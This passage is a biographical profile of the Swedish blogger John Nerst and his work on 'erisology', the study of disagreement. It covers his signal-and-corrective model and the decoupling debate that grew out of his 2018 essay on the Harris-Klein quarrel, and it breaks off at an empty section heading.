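# John Nerst, Author of the Blog Everything Studies: A Professional Biography

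## Education, early work and the start of Everything Studies

John Nerst is a Swedish engineer and essayist who writes the blog Everything Studies. The blog is mainly about why people disagree and why they so often fail to understand each other when they argue. He coined the word "erisology" for the study of disagreement, after Eris, the Greek goddess of discord. His long 2018 essay on a public quarrel between the podcaster Sam Harris and the journalist Ezra Klein was read well beyond his regular audience. He published a book, *Competitive Sensemaking*, in February 2026.

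His work belongs to the rationalist blogosphere, a loose network of sites about reasoning, bias and argument. The best known are LessWrong, a community forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, and Slate Star Codex, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who has continued it since 2021 as Astral Codex Ten. Writers in this network comment at length on each other's posts and borrow each other's terms.

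### Degree and jobs

Nerst has a master's degree in sociotechnical systems engineering, according to the author note for his *Competitive Sensemaking*. Such systems depend on people and rules as much as on machinery. A power grid, for instance, needs prices, regulators and reasonably predictable customers as well as cables. The five-year programme was new when he took it. Its designers had cut the engineering down to what the title of engineer required and filled the rest with history, philosophy, economics and studies of technology in society.

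This gave Nerst a broad academic background, which he calls "a shapeless academic belt" in Everything Studies' *About/Start here*. It includes mathematics, philosophy, history, computer science, economics, law, psychology, geography and social science. He writes that he therefore mostly thinks about how fields, ways of thinking and people differ, and about patterns in one place that resemble patterns elsewhere. Mathematics seems to have shaped his thinking most. In *Erisology with John Nerst* (2021), he told the podcast host Will Jarvis that he could not really imagine what it is like not to think easily in mathematical terms.

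Nerst has given only the titles of his jobs. On the blog he called himself a "thirty-something generalist" with "Analyst" as his job title. In 2019 he was a data scientist, and the 2026 author note lists him as a "technologist and trend analyst". He has never presented himself as a scholar. When a reader who worked on climate research asked for papers to cite in talks, Nerst replied that he had written none, since he was not an academic.

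### Science studies, and a partial change of mind

The degree included science and technology studies, a field in which historians, sociologists and anthropologists examine scientists much as they would any other community. Nerst's course reading included work by three well-known scholars in the field. Andrew Pickering, a physicist turned sociologist, wrote a history of how particle physicists came to believe in quarks. Evelyn Fox Keller, who also trained in physics, wrote about gender and metaphor in science. Sharon Traweek did anthropological fieldwork among high-energy physicists in the United States and Japan.

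The reading annoyed him at first, as it often does people with a technical education. Much of this annoyance comes from methodological relativism, a rule that many writers of such work follow. Under this rule, a historian may not explain why scientists accepted a theory by saying that the theory was correct.

There is a decent argument for the rule, though it sounds perverse when put so briefly. In the late eighteenth century, chemists disagreed about what happens when things burn. Antoine Lavoisier held that burning substances combine with a gas, oxygen. Joseph Priestley, who had isolated the same gas, held that they give off a substance called phlogiston. Oxygen exists and phlogiston does not, but no chemist of the time could look that up, so it can't explain why Lavoisier's theory won. Chemists could be swayed only by what they had, which was weighings, apparatus of varying quality, teachers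 they trusted and a new chemical vocabulary that some of them liked and others did not. The historian should therefore describe those things. The rule also blocks the lazy habit of explaining the winners by the evidence and the losers by their prejudices. In the 1970s the sociologist David Bloor made this into a demand for symmetry, meaning that the same kinds of cause should explain true beliefs and false ones.

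Leaving a theory's truth out of an explanation is a rule about method, and it does not imply that the truth had no effect on the outcome. Lavoisier's balance gave the readings it did partly because of what was in the flask, however anyone interpreted them afterwards. Defenders of the claim that truth had no effect reply that people have to interpret readings. That is true, but it shows only that the outcome of a dispute does not depend on the world alone.

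Nerst came to accept some of this work and continued to reject some of it, and his later remarks suggest roughly where he drew the line. He told Jarvis that most statements are much more ambiguous than people think, and that people bring different frameworks to what they hear. A sociologist of science could say the same. He also said that people today grow up exposed to such different things that one could say they live in different worlds, but immediately added "not literally". He was talking about individuals, not laboratories, so these remarks are not a worked-out philosophy of science. Still, the qualification would fit someone who finds the constructionists useful on how beliefs form but does not want to give up a shared reality.

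He also wrote about the quarrel itself. He recommends "Science, the Constructionists, and Reality" and "Postmodernism vs. the Pomoid Cluster" to new readers as studies of particular issues. Irritation seems to have been productive for him more generally. He describes his relationship with traditional philosophy as one of love and irritation, and he told Jarvis that it had always irritated him a lot to see people misrepresent what others think.

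### Forums, a thesis and the sociobiology dispute

Nerst read arguments on internet forums for about twenty years, and he told Jarvis he had been more or less addicted to them before social media took over. He came to recognize patterns in how people misunderstood each other, whether by accident, deliberately, or in some half-deliberate way that was harder to name. The last kind puzzled him for years, because he could not tell whether people who misdescribed their opponents knew they were doing it.

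Nerst also names as influences an unpublished student thesis in philosophy and, more prominently, *Defenders of the Truth* (2000) by the sociologist Ullica Segerstråle. Segerstråle's book is a history of the dispute over sociobiology, the study of social behaviour in evolutionary terms. In 1975 the Harvard biologist Edward O. Wilson published a large survey of the subject, mostly about animals, with a last chapter on humans. A group of critics that included his Harvard colleagues Richard Lewontin and Stephen Jay Gould attacked it as poor science that lent support to reactionary politics, and the argument went on for decades.

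Segerstråle interviewed people on both sides and found that neither camp matched the other's picture of it. Wilson did not have the political programme that his critics read into the book. The critics had stricter ideas about what counted as good science, and they thought claims about human nature needed unusually strong support because weak ones could do so much harm, so they were not simply putting politics before science. The title refers to each side's belief that it was defending the truth.

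The case is nearly ideal for someone with Nerst's interests. The parties were eminent scientists with access to the same evidence and ample time, so ignorance and haste explain little of their disagreement. It also has much in common with the Harris-Klein quarrel, which he wrote about in 2018. In both, one side wanted to discuss a scientific claim on its own, while the other would not separate it from its history and consequences.

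Nerst also came to the subject through an interest in taste. He told Jarvis that he had long been fascinated by why people like different music, films and books, and that he thought this was connected to why they differ over politics or philosophy. His example was a gigue from Bach's fifth French Suite. He had read Douglas Hofstadter's description of its counterpoint before hearing it, and played it only to see whether he could follow the explanation. It sounded perfect to him the first time, "like a lock and key". He concluded that habit cannot fully explain taste, and that inborn differences of temperament probably play some part, though an indirect one. The anecdote is weak evidence about where taste comes from, but it shows why he connects music with political opinion.

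### The blog

The first post on Everything Studies was called "Origin Story". Two of Nerst's later remarks, both giving round figures, date it to around 2016. In the interview with Jarvis, published in late June 2021, he said that he had been blogging for more than five years, so he must have begun by the first half of 2016. In *Introducing Competitive Sensemaking*, his 2026 blog post announcing the book, he wrote that the book builds on writing that goes back ten years.

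Nerst means the blog's name seriously. He writes that it covers everything, or at least everything "my nerdy, hyperabstracted thinking style can be applied to". He says he would be "all over it" if there were a real field called Everything Studies, in which people fitted models and theories from different disciplines together into a "System of Systems". The newsletter directory Reletter gives the blog's tagline as "I have an abstraction problem".

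Nerst did not start the blog solely to write about disagreement. He told Jarvis that he had never exactly settled on the subject and had come to it because it combined several of his interests. He recalled writing, in his first or second post, that the things people disagree about probably overlap rather well with the things that are interesting to think about. On that view, a blog about everything and a blog about disagreement would cover similar subjects. In his later guide for new readers, he said that most of his posts had some bearing on erisology.

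The remaining posts include reactions to David Foster Wallace's novel *Infinite Jest*, a rant about the film *Arrival*, and more abstract pieces on how art produces its effects. In others he discusses what biology means for human thought and behaviour, or complains about philosophy. In 2021 he published a post of several thousand words praising a visual encyclopedia he had owned as a child. He told Jarvis that this post was mostly for himself.

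Nerst also set out to write an article every year about the Eurovision Song Contest, the annual televised competition between mostly European countries. In the first, he explained why he loves it. In the second, he analysed voting patterns as a map of national tastes, and in the third he treated the contest as a machine for making meaning. Each year the contest produces a large public record of how people in different countries judge the same songs, which is useful to a data analyst who wonders why tastes differ.

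Nerst did this work outside any institution, with a Patreon page for readers who wanted to support it. He worked slowly. In the 2021 interview he mentioned one article he had been meaning to write "any day now" for about six years, and another he had been working on for years.

Other bloggers responded to the work he finished. Nerst published "30 Fundamentals", a list of his background beliefs and attitudes, to show readers where he was starting from. In July 2018 drossbucket, a blogger in the same circle, responded with *20 Fundamentals* (2018), which mixed factual beliefs with emotional attitudes and focused on assumptions basic enough to set drossbucket visibly apart from other people. The post also quoted Nerst's remark on Twitter that beliefs do not follow from fundamental axioms, but are not a bean bag in which "nothing is downstream from everything else" either.

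Other writers also influenced Nerst. *The Elephant in the Brain*, by the economist Robin Hanson and the writer Kevin Simler, argues that much human behaviour is social manoeuvring of which people are unaware. Nerst told Jarvis that he had thought the unconscious mind capable only of simple things such as drives and appetites until the book persuaded him that it could make sophisticated strategic calculations. This partly answered his old question about the half-deliberate misunderstandings on the forums. He also wrote a post about the book with "lament" in its title. Simler later warmly endorsed *Competitive Sensemaking*, as did Scott Alexander and David Chapman, who wrote the online book *Meaningness*. Endorsements are meant to sell a book, so they count for little as criticism, but these names give a fair idea of the circles in which Nerst had found readers.

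## Erisology and his main ideas about disagreement

### The word

Nerst made up the word "erisology" in the first years of the blog because the subject he wanted to write about had no name. He told Jarvis that biology is the knowledge of life and astronomy is the knowledge of the stars, but that there was no such word for the knowledge of disagreement. He wanted disagreement to have its own school subject and bookshop section, so that the public, and not mainly university departments, would see it as something one can know about. At least one reader seems to have felt the same lack, since *The Atlantic* headed its *Letters* (2019) on erisology with the complaint "We never get formal teaching in how to argue".

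Erisology is mainly about disagreements that fail. In the definition Jesse Singal quotes in *The New Science of How to Argue—Constructively* (2019), a disagreement is unsuccessful if the people in it understand each other no better than when they started, usually because they have talked past each other or traded insults. In a really unsuccessful one, they push each other further apart, which Nerst thinks is "disturbingly common". By this definition, two people can disagree successfully without changing their opinions, but not if one of them simply gives in without understanding the other's view.

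Eris is a fitting namesake for erisology because of how she starts a conflict in Greek myth. She throws a golden apple marked "for the fairest" among the guests at a wedding. Three goddesses each assume it is meant for them, and their dispute leads to the Trojan War. Nerst's point is that Eris needed only an ambiguous message and an audience that would interpret it in its own favour.

Nerst has also described the subject more broadly, as the fact that people have different beliefs and tastes and react differently to things. He asks whether a person can describe how another mind differs from their own and, to some extent, simulate it. Many disciplines have part of the answer. Psychologists and political scientists study opinions, historians and anthropologists study how thinking varies over time and between places, philosophers study concepts, rhetoricians know how to persuade, and economists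 know what people gain by persuading. According to Singal, Nerst's list runs to more than a dozen fields and includes post-structuralist theory, which is an unusual choice for an engineer, but less so for Nerst because he had read science studies.

In *Erisology, the study of disagreement* (2019), an interview with Julia Galef on the podcast Rationally Speaking, Nerst compared erisology to behavioural economics but declined to call erisology a science. The comparison is partly apt, because behavioural economists took much of what they needed from psychologists who had studied judgement for years and brought it to people who had not been using it. But they also ran many experiments, while Nerst has worked as an essayist.

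### Low-resolution beliefs

Nerst uses the term "low-resolution beliefs" for beliefs so abstract that they work more like stories than factual claims, such as "capitalists exploit workers" and "let entrepreneurs create wealth". Each has a cast of characters and a moral. Neither specifies which capitalists or entrepreneurs, how often, or compared with what, and anyone can find real cases that fit either. Asking whether such a belief is simply true or false is therefore seldom useful.

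Nerst had a friend in gender studies with whom he agreed on most particular facts but not on the general picture. A general picture may depend not only on the facts but also on which ones people choose to put in the foreground and which they treat as exceptions. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *The Signal and the Corrective*, one of Nerst's best-known essays, gave a more practical reason for such disagreements. The reader argued that settling whether markets are generally good would require arguing through hundreds of separate facts and then weighing them against each other, and that the weighing is highly subjective.

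Nerst's example of the friend is a single case, and we have only his side of it. People who agree on most facts may also differ on the few that matter most. Evidence can still bear on a vague belief, since one can often break the belief into narrower questions. For example, economists can study whether employers pay less because a town has few other jobs, and the answer should affect how much importance people give to exploitation.

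### Signal and corrective

*The Signal and the Corrective* tries to explain how people can accept the same points and still be opponents. Nerst takes "signal" from information theory, where it means the part of a transmission that carries the message, as opposed to the noise. People who believe in a narrative feel they have cleared away the noise and kept the essence. But the discarded noise contains other signals, which other people may think are stronger and more important.

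Nerst illustrates this with a zebra. Everyone agrees on what it looks like, but some people may think of it as a white horse with black stripes and others as a black horse with white stripes. The difference doesn't matter until people make a political issue of whether zebras are fundamentally white.

Nerst describes a person's view as having a signal, which is the basic attitude, and a corrective, which covers the ways in which that attitude fails to match reality. In politics, for example, one person thinks free markets work best as a rule, but they fail in some cases and hurt some people, so there should be a safety net. Another thinks capitalism rewards greed and is morally corrupt, but planned economies have worked badly, so we need markets anyway.

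Suppose the first person's attitude to markets is +5 and the corrective is −3, while the second person's attitude is −5 and the corrective is +4. On a specific issue, such as unemployment insurance, both apply their correctives and end up fairly close, at +2 and −1. When they discuss capitalism in general, they compare only their signals, which are ten points apart. Their difference therefore looks smaller than it is when they discuss specific issues and larger than it is when they discuss principles. Nerst thinks this is partly why local politics is less terrible than national politics.

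The model also accounts for Nerst's observation that he changes sides depending on whom he is talking to. With an opponent, he defends his signal and doesn't mention the corrective, even though the opponent would agree with it. Among people who share his signal, he argues for the corrective. He defines ideologues as people without correctives, and groupthink as a situation in which nobody is allowed to mention them.

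The order in which people praise and criticize something matters a good deal. "The market is effective but amoral" and "the market is amoral but effective" contain the same two judgements, yet few people would be equally happy with both. In a passage that the blogger JonLuca reprints in *What's better* (2019), Nerst writes that people accept criticism of what they support only after the critic has shown respect for their basic view. He will listen to complaints about how scientists work, but only from someone who first grants that science is the best way to get reliable knowledge. Otherwise he suspects that the valid complaints are being used to make room for something unscientific. Similarly, he has doubts about consumerism, but is slower to agree when a colleague who sympathizes with a communist party raises them.

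This claim is more about trust than logic, and the suspicion is sometimes reasonable, since a speaker's known sympathies are some evidence of where the argument is going. An older experiment gives some support to part of the advice. During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues played American soldiers radio talks arguing that the war against Japan would be long. A version that also mentioned the opposing arguments had more effect on men who had initially disagreed, while the one-sided version had more effect on men who already agreed. Hovland's team did not test whether the concession has to come first, which is the more distinctive part of Nerst's idea and would be easy to test.

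Galef's dispute with the economist Russ Roberts over survey data illustrates the model. Both could accept that people often answer inaccurately about themselves, but that their answers still contain some information. Roughly, Galef treats the informativeness of surveys as the main truth and their flaws as the corrective, while Roberts, a long-standing sceptic about what statistics can settle, does the reverse. Roberts then seems to be dismissing evidence if he lists flaws, and Galef seems credulous if she defends the surveys. Each could make agreement easier by first granting that the other's main point has some validity. They could also stop debating surveys in general and ask whether a particular survey is good enough for a particular purpose.

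But the case also shows a weakness in the model. How much information survey answers contain is partly a factual question, which researchers can investigate by comparing what people report with what they do. People who seem to disagree about what to emphasize may instead have different estimates of how informative the answers are, and more data would reduce that disagreement.

Another reader in the LessWrong discussion of *The Signal and the Corrective* thought Nerst had taken a useful idea a little too far. The reader argued that people build their general views out of conversations about details, and that most end up with complicated views that they keep adjusting. Someone who argues differently in different company is, in this reader's view, doing fine and understands nuance. This is a fair criticism of the idea that hidden assumptions are a major problem in public debate. It is a weaker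 objection to the model, because Nerst also assumes that most people are fairly moderate. He largely leaves open where signals come from and what makes them change.

Others have used the term differently. In *Erisology*, a friend of Nerst's who posts on a music and culture forum as sus describes the signal as the dominant view that a speaker believes the audience holds. Critics who praise pop extravagantly, for example, may be pushing back against an older assumption that only rock is serious. This is a good observation, but Nerst uses "signal" to mean the speaker's own basic attitude.

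JonLuca uses the essay to introduce a disagreement about standards. A stopped clock is better than one that runs five minutes fast if one counts correct moments, since it is exactly right twice a day and the fast clock never is. It is much worse if one measures the typical error, because it is off by about three hours on average. Once the two parties notice that they are using different standards, they can discuss which one suits the purpose of a clock. A signal is harder to make explicit because the person who has it experiences it as the essence of the matter.

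### Self-serving interpretation

Nerst noticed early on that people read the same phrase differently depending on what they want to be true. His example was "the War on Christmas", the name some American conservatives give to the replacement of Christian greetings and symbols with neutral ones. Opponents tend to take the phrase to mean an organized campaign to abolish the holiday, which is easy to ridicule, while sympathizers tend to hear the much more modest claim that shops and public bodies now mention Christmas less than they used to. Both groups then feel that the facts are on their side. Nerst's post defended the concept only in a limited sense, and he later cited it as an example of arguing for a corrective when nobody else around him would.

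Nerst wrote the case study the year before *The Signal and the Corrective*, and years before he read *The Elephant in the Brain*, which came out in January 2018. He probably wrote the case study in about 2016 and the essay in about 2017.

"The Prince and the Figurehead", which he wrote after reading the book, adds an explanation for the half-deliberate misrepresentation that had puzzled him on the forums. He told Jarvis that the mind has more than one actor, including something like a "sleazy advisor" who feeds the conscious self propaganda so that it can keep feeling honest without doing the dirty work. When we dislike someone, the advisor picks an unreasonable interpretation of what they said. We then believe we dislike them because they are unreasonable, although the dislike probably came first.

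All this happens before we are aware of it, so the chosen interpretation seems to be the only one. One of Nerst's readers compared this to chess. Beginners have to think about which moves are legal, better players no longer notice the illegal ones, and experts hardly see the bad ones. Similarly, an adult who has become good at arguing may see only the interpretations that help their own side.

There is good evidence that loyalty affects what people perceive. In 1954 the psychologists Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril showed students from Princeton and Dartmouth the same film of a rough football game between their universities. The Princeton students counted about twice as many violations by the Dartmouth team as the Dartmouth students did. Nerst goes further with his idea of the advisor, which assumes that the bias is strategic and serves the person's social position. As Hanson notes in *What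 Hidden Motives Imply*, he and Simler applied their thesis to common practices and institutions. Nerst extended it to how people read single sentences. The extension is plausible, but a strategic misreading is hard for an observer to tell from an honest one, and it is tempting to see the advisor only in other people.

Nerst thinks practice can help. One exercise in the curriculum he sketched to Jarvis is to take a news story with a clear villain and invent a version in which that person is sympathetic. He also recommends the attitude of a competent traveller, who expects to misunderstand and be misunderstood. He said most people would agree with such advice if asked, but would not think of it in the middle of an argument. He compared this with mathematics, which children study for ten years without learning to think that way naturally. He has got into the habit of constantly looking for other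 interpretations, but is not sure he can recommend it, because it makes being part of a group harder to enjoy.

### The Tilted Political Compass

The usual political compass is a square chart with economic left and right on one axis and authority and liberty on the other. In the two-part "The Tilted Political Compass", Nerst rotated the chart and discussed left and right in the first part and up and down in the second. Part of the chart's appeal is that it has room for people who feel at home in neither main political camp.

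A theory Nerst outlined to Jarvis illustrates the kind of attitude he looks for beneath party positions. In a small group, everyone remembers who is trustworthy and who contributes. Large societies have too many strangers for that, so they use money, which Nerst treats as a formal kind of social credit. Money often doesn't match people's sense of who deserves what, and he thinks many of the big political divisions are about how to deal with this mismatch. Some people feel something is wrong with exchange between strangers who then go their separate ways, a feeling Nerst shares only weakly.

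He supported this with a point from the philosopher Joseph Heath, who had found that one proposed socialist economy would work very much like a market. The main difference was that people were supposed to contribute out of care for the community rather than self-interest. If Heath is right, at least some of the disagreement over socialism is about motives more than mechanisms. But people also disagree about taxes and welfare because they stand to gain or lose by them, and Nerst's theory does little to explain those disagreements.

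### A survey proposal, and the objection from existing fields

When Galef asked what he would study with a million dollars, Nerst proposed surveys that let people answer that a question makes no sense to them. A pollster might ask whether capitalists exploit workers, with five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Someone who picks the middle one may be undecided, may think the statement is true about half the time, or may find it too vague to judge. An extra option would identify the last group. It would also show whether people reject their opponents' slogans as meaningless while finding their own clear, as one would expect if low-resolution beliefs work like stories.

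Pollsters have long known about part of this problem. Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a Public Affairs Act that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Nerst is interested in a different failure, in which the words refer to something real but mean too little, or too many things, to the person answering.

Such surveys would give him a kind of evidence that his main ideas lack. Low-resolution beliefs, signal and corrective, the sleazy advisor and the tilted compass all rest on observation and argument, not on tests of his own. Much of the observation is of himself. He told Jarvis that the differences he finds important are usually ones where he is at one end of the scale, and that he probably misses others where he is in the middle. It unnerved him a little when readers took his posts very seriously, since "it's always speculation".

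Academics and others have also questioned whether the subject needs a new name. In July 2021, the hosts of the rhetoric podcast re:verb objected in *re:joinder* that rhetoric, philosophy and argumentation theory had long studied the subject. They also criticized Nerst for claiming a "new science", but that phrase came from the headline of Singal's article, and Nerst had declined to use it.

Nerst's reply to the general objection is that the findings exist but lack a common centre, and that no institution puts them together in a form the public can use. The studies by Hovland, Hastorf and Bishop support him. They came out of wartime propaganda research, social psychology and polling, and someone who wanted to argue better would be unlikely to come across all three. His reply is weaker for argumentation theory, which has its own journals and conferences and deals directly with failed arguments.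 In 1985 the philosopher Robert Fogelin described "deep disagreements", in which the parties share too few background beliefs for argument to work, a topic very close to Nerst's. His case is therefore stronger for making erisology a popular subject, with its own section in bookshops, than for claiming a gap in scholarship.

The political scientist Emily Thorson objected to Nerst's claim that no one needs to be convinced that online debate is needlessly hostile. She said that she did, or at least that she needed convincing that the problem was serious enough to require a new discipline. In remarks reproduced in the Maxwell School's *Thorson weighs in on study of uncivil online discourse in The Atlantic* (2019), she argued that much of the trouble online is a symptom of larger and older problems, such as racism and misogyny, and that time would be better spent on those. She may well be right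 about much online abuse, but her explanation is less convincing for disputes like the one over sociobiology, which began long before social media. Nerst has the impression that unsuccessful disagreement is very common, but it would take empirical evidence to show how much of it stems from these larger problems.

Hanson and Simler's book met a similar response. Reviewers treated it as psychology and said that psychologists had long accepted its thesis. Hanson replies that the book's contribution was to apply the thesis to ten areas of life where specialists had not taken it into account. Nerst's defence is much the same. The book has sold more than 60,000 copies, but few specialists in those areas reviewed it, because it did not count as part of their field.

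## The 2018 essay on decoupling and the attention it brought

Nerst's most widely read essay, "A Deep Dive into the Harris-Klein Controversy", came out in spring 2018. It helped make "decoupling" a common word in online argument, although the part about decoupling was a late addition.

### The quarrel between Harris and Klein

In 2017 Sam Harris interviewed the conservative social scientist Charles Murray on his podcast. Murray and the psychologist Richard Herrnstein wrote *The Bell Curve* (1994), a book about intelligence in American life. Its most disputed part discusses whether genes contribute to the difference in average IQ scores between black and white Americans. Students at Middlebury College had recently shouted Murray down at a lecture on another subject, and Harris thought Murray's critics had treated him dishonestly. The psychologists Turkheimer, Harden and Nisbett (2017) then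 attacked the interview in *Charles Murray is once again peddling junk science about race and IQ*, published on Vox, the news site that Ezra Klein edited.

Harris and Klein began to exchange emails the next day. Klein suggested that Harris invite Richard Nisbett or another expert if he wanted to discuss intelligence in depth. The quarrel resumed in March 2018, when Harris promoted a newspaper article by the geneticist David Reich as support for his position. Harris published the emails, and in April they recorded a two-hour conversation. Harris (2018) wrote "Let that suffice" on the page with the emails and added a link to the conversation.

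Harris thought that what the data showed was a scientific question, and that people deserved equal treatment whatever the answer. He blamed the hostility towards Murray on "dishonesty and hypocrisy and moral cowardice". Klein quoted the phrase in a reply that the Genetic Literacy Project excerpted.

Klein thought the history was part of the subject because Americans had used the belief in black inferiority to justify slavery and later to explain away inequality. As far as he could see, neither Harris nor Murray had mentioned slavery or segregation in more than 20,000 words of conversation. He also thought Harris identified with Murray because both had faced angry critics. Harris insisted that he was not thinking tribally, but Klein disagreed.

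### What Nerst argued

Nerst went through the quarrel in detail and asked why two intelligent people had got so little out of it. He later told Jarvis that much of the dispute was about whether one can judge a controversial scientific claim on its scientific merits alone, or only in light of its history and politics. If so, more evidence about IQ would not have helped much, because the two did not agree on what counted as relevant.

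In the essay's last section, he called people who easily separate a claim from its context "high decouplers". They rely on what he called a magic ritual, in which the speaker says "By X, I don't mean Y" and expects listeners to disregard Y. The ritual does not work for "low decouplers", who believe that ideas come with a history, and sometimes with obligations, and that whoever puts an idea forward becomes responsible for both.

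Nerst thought that science, engineering and analytic philosophy attract people with a knack for decoupling, who then learn to take it for granted. Novelists, poets, journalists and politicians depend on the associations that a decoupler would remove. Harris, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, and Klein, a political journalist, fit this pattern well. Nerst thought low decouplers wrongly see decouplers as lacking empathy for the people an idea might threaten, while decouplers wrongly see low decouplers as biased and unable to think straight.

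### Where the word came from

Nerst added this section as an afterthought. He told Jarvis that a few days before finishing the essay, he had read a post about "cognitive decoupling" by drossbucket, the blogger who later answered his list of fundamentals. The post drew on Sylvia Plath's novel *The Bell Jar*, whose narrator hates the sterile abstractions of physics but loves the sensory fullness of biology. Nerst thought this contrast might have something to do with Harris and Klein.

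The term comes from the psychologist Keith Stanovich. It most likely reached Nerst through the mathematician and blogger Sarah Constantin, who had written about Stanovich's work, and then through drossbucket, who built on Constantin's writing. When Jarvis's co-host, Quinn Lewandowski, mentioned first seeing the word in Constantin's writing, Nerst agreed that she was one of the people who had passed it on. Singal's article in *The Atlantic* mentions Constantin and Stanovich but not drossbucket.

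In Constantin's summary, Stanovich's decoupling is the ability to block out context and experience and just follow formal rules. It helps people do well on intelligence tests, and on the tests of bias that correlate with intelligence. A typical task is to judge the argument that all living things need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are living things. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow, because the premises don't rule out nonliving things that need water. Many people accept the argument because they already know that roses are alive.

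Psychologists use such a test to measure who can ignore what they know when they are supposed to, whereas Harris and Klein disagreed about whether one should. Klein could presumably see the flaw in the argument about roses and still think it irresponsible to discuss Murray's claims without mentioning slavery. Nerst had therefore extended the name of an ability to something closer to a standard of conduct. He had no data on whether the two go together, but he guessed, plausibly, that they do, because people who enjoy formal abstraction may be more inclined to think politics irrelevant to science.

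Constantin speculated that there was a "cognitive decoupling elite" of people who reason well about probability, are more often men, and have usually studied some mathematics at university. She expected them to be as prone to dogmatism as anyone else, which people who use "decoupling" as a compliment tend to forget.

### From two kinds of people to two sets of norms

Jacob Falkovich, a rationalist blogger, replied in May 2018 with *The context is conflict* on his blog, Putanumonit. He suspected that the context people care about most is affiliation, meaning whom an idea helps and whom it hurts. He also linked decoupling to Scott Alexander's distinction between "mistake theorists", who treat politics like medicine and look for the right diagnosis, and "conflict theorists", who treat it as a war between groups. Falkovich thought conflict theorists could usually impose their approach on mistake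 theorists, because one side can start a war alone but can't have an honest debate without the other.

Falkovich clearly preferred decoupling, but he granted that the people who praise rational thinking are often "white guys who are good at math", like himself, and that they benefit from it. One of his readers, who was more of a contextualiser but also a mistake theorist, objected to the pairing of decoupling with mistake theory. The reader argued that context is often just additional data, so people who leave it out get the wrong answer. This is a good objection because it applies even to someone who cares only about the truth.

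Falkovich then wrote about the subject for a wider audience in the online magazine Quillette (2018). He wrote that Harris saw Murray as a scientist well within the academic consensus, while Klein saw him as a "policy entrepreneur" with reprehensible policies. In Falkovich's view, the two men had different modes of thought, not just different emphases. His claim is stronger than Nerst's tentative one, but it is based on the same single quarrel.

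On LessWrong, Chris Leong described decoupling and contextualizing as two sets of expectations rather than two kinds of people. In the current version of *Decoupling vs Contextualizing Norms*, he asks readers to imagine data showing that people born in even-numbered years commit murder at twice the usual rate. Under decoupling norms, a speaker may simply state this, and anyone who raises the implications is probably careless or trying to deflect. Under contextualizing norms, a responsible speaker considers the stigma and at least adds a disclaimer. Leong thinks some places should be kept for decoupled discussion, but that it takes wisdom to know when a subject is too charged for it.

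Treating decoupling as a norm was an improvement in at least one respect, since a fixed trait can't easily explain why the same person can follow one norm in a seminar and another at a funeral. It also gave people a quick way to say what sort of conversation they wanted. Dozens of later posts and comments link to Leong's post, the latest from December 2025. In September 2019, a rationalist group in Los Angeles held a meeting on "Strategies for Inducing Decoupling".

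### Criticism of the idea

Some LessWrong users doubted that contextualising was a single thing, since everybody wants some context. Even a decoupler would complain if the person quoting the murder figures failed to mention that they came from a single town. In a reply from November 2019, Zack M. Davis argued that people really disagree about which context is relevant, and that talk of "contextualising norms" could make it respectable to derail a discussion for political reasons. He had mostly seen the phrase used for stonewalling. Others had found it useful in heated discussions, and one user said it had remained an important part of their vocabulary.

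Another user thought that decoupling might be a real and fairly rare habit, while its supposed opposite was a mixture. A novelist who works with associations, a publicist who uses them as a weapon and a careful person who worries about consequences do not obviously have much in common. This seems right, and it is a problem for Nerst's essay as well as Leong's post, since Nerst had grouped storytellers, journalists and politicians together. The term "low decoupler" at least has the advantage of describing only what these people do not do.

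*A high decoupling failure*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises decoupling itself. It argues that high decouplers think about legalising drugs or protecting hate speech as if only the law would change. They are exasperated when others object that this would encourage drug use or hatred, because they think a law can permit something without anyone approving of it. But laws and cultural approval influence each other, so changing one may well change the other. Decouplers could correct this by adding culture to their model, but someone used to separating questions may not notice that an important connection is missing.

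Newspaper readers met the word through another quarrel. In February 2020 the biologist Richard Dawkins tweeted that one could deplore eugenics on moral grounds, but that it would of course work in practice, as it does for cows and dogs. Many people thought he favoured eugenics, which he then denied. Chivers (2020), a science writer who calls himself an obvious high decoupler, wrote on the website UnHerd that Dawkins thought he had performed Nerst's ritual, but that it had failed for many readers.

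Chivers applied the same idea to Andrew Sabisky, a British government adviser who had just resigned over old remarks. Sabisky had written that much of the alarm about female genital mutilation in Britain looked like a "moral panic". Chivers took this to mean that the practice was rare in Britain, but others took it to mean that the practice did not matter. A writer in The Critic later recalled learning about decoupling through the Dawkins affair, and quoted Chivers's explanation of it.

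Chivers noted that Dawkins never explained why he had brought up eugenics. But Chivers's account leaves out that people usually have a reason for raising a subject, and that it is sensible to wonder what the reason is.

Rebecca Brown (2022) made a more general case for this in *Decoupling, Contextualising and Rationality*, a post on an Oxford University ethics blog. Brown agreed that philosophers need to decouple to discuss thought experiments like the trolley problem, but argued that context is often evidence about how far to trust a claim. If a company paid for the trial that found its drug effective, one should be less confident in the result. Context also affects meaning. If a member of the Taliban and a lifelong campaigner for women's rights both said that it is acceptable for women to stay at home, listeners would be right to understand them differently.

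Brown's argument covers only part of what Klein was doing. Murray's political aims may be a reason to check his evidence more carefully, but the harm a claim might do is not evidence against it. People who worry about stigma also need a moral argument.

### Nerst's second thoughts

Brown had the impression that Nerst and Chivers had to make an effort not to call decoupling more rational. She notes that Nerst first described it as a skill that low decouplers lack, and that he revised this in a follow-up post, presumably "Decoupling Revisited".

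By 2021 his doubts had grown. When Jarvis asked what decoupling was, his short answer was that he did not know what it meant. He said he had not thought through the exact wording because the blog was small and he did not expect it to matter much. People had since quoted those passages repeatedly, and he felt he had overstated his case. He also disliked that some people had used the word to attack each other.

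He was also unhappy that "decoupling" had come to refer, on Twitter, mostly to whether politics should be relevant to controversial science, which was quite different from what Stanovich had meant. Nerst thought of decoupling as a family of meanings, with the political one peripheral. He cared more about the difference between the formal and exact, such as program code, and the vague and sensory, which he thought strongly affected what kind of work people like. He enjoys problems with sharp boundaries and complete information, and finds it stressful when his job requires him to work without them.

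Nerst is partly responsible for the political meaning of "decoupling", since he introduced the idea at the end of an essay about race and IQ. The word has also had gentler uses, as when Lewandowski sent the essay to a philosophy professor and said it helped them discuss why they reacted so differently to the same texts.

### Podcasts and *The Atlantic*

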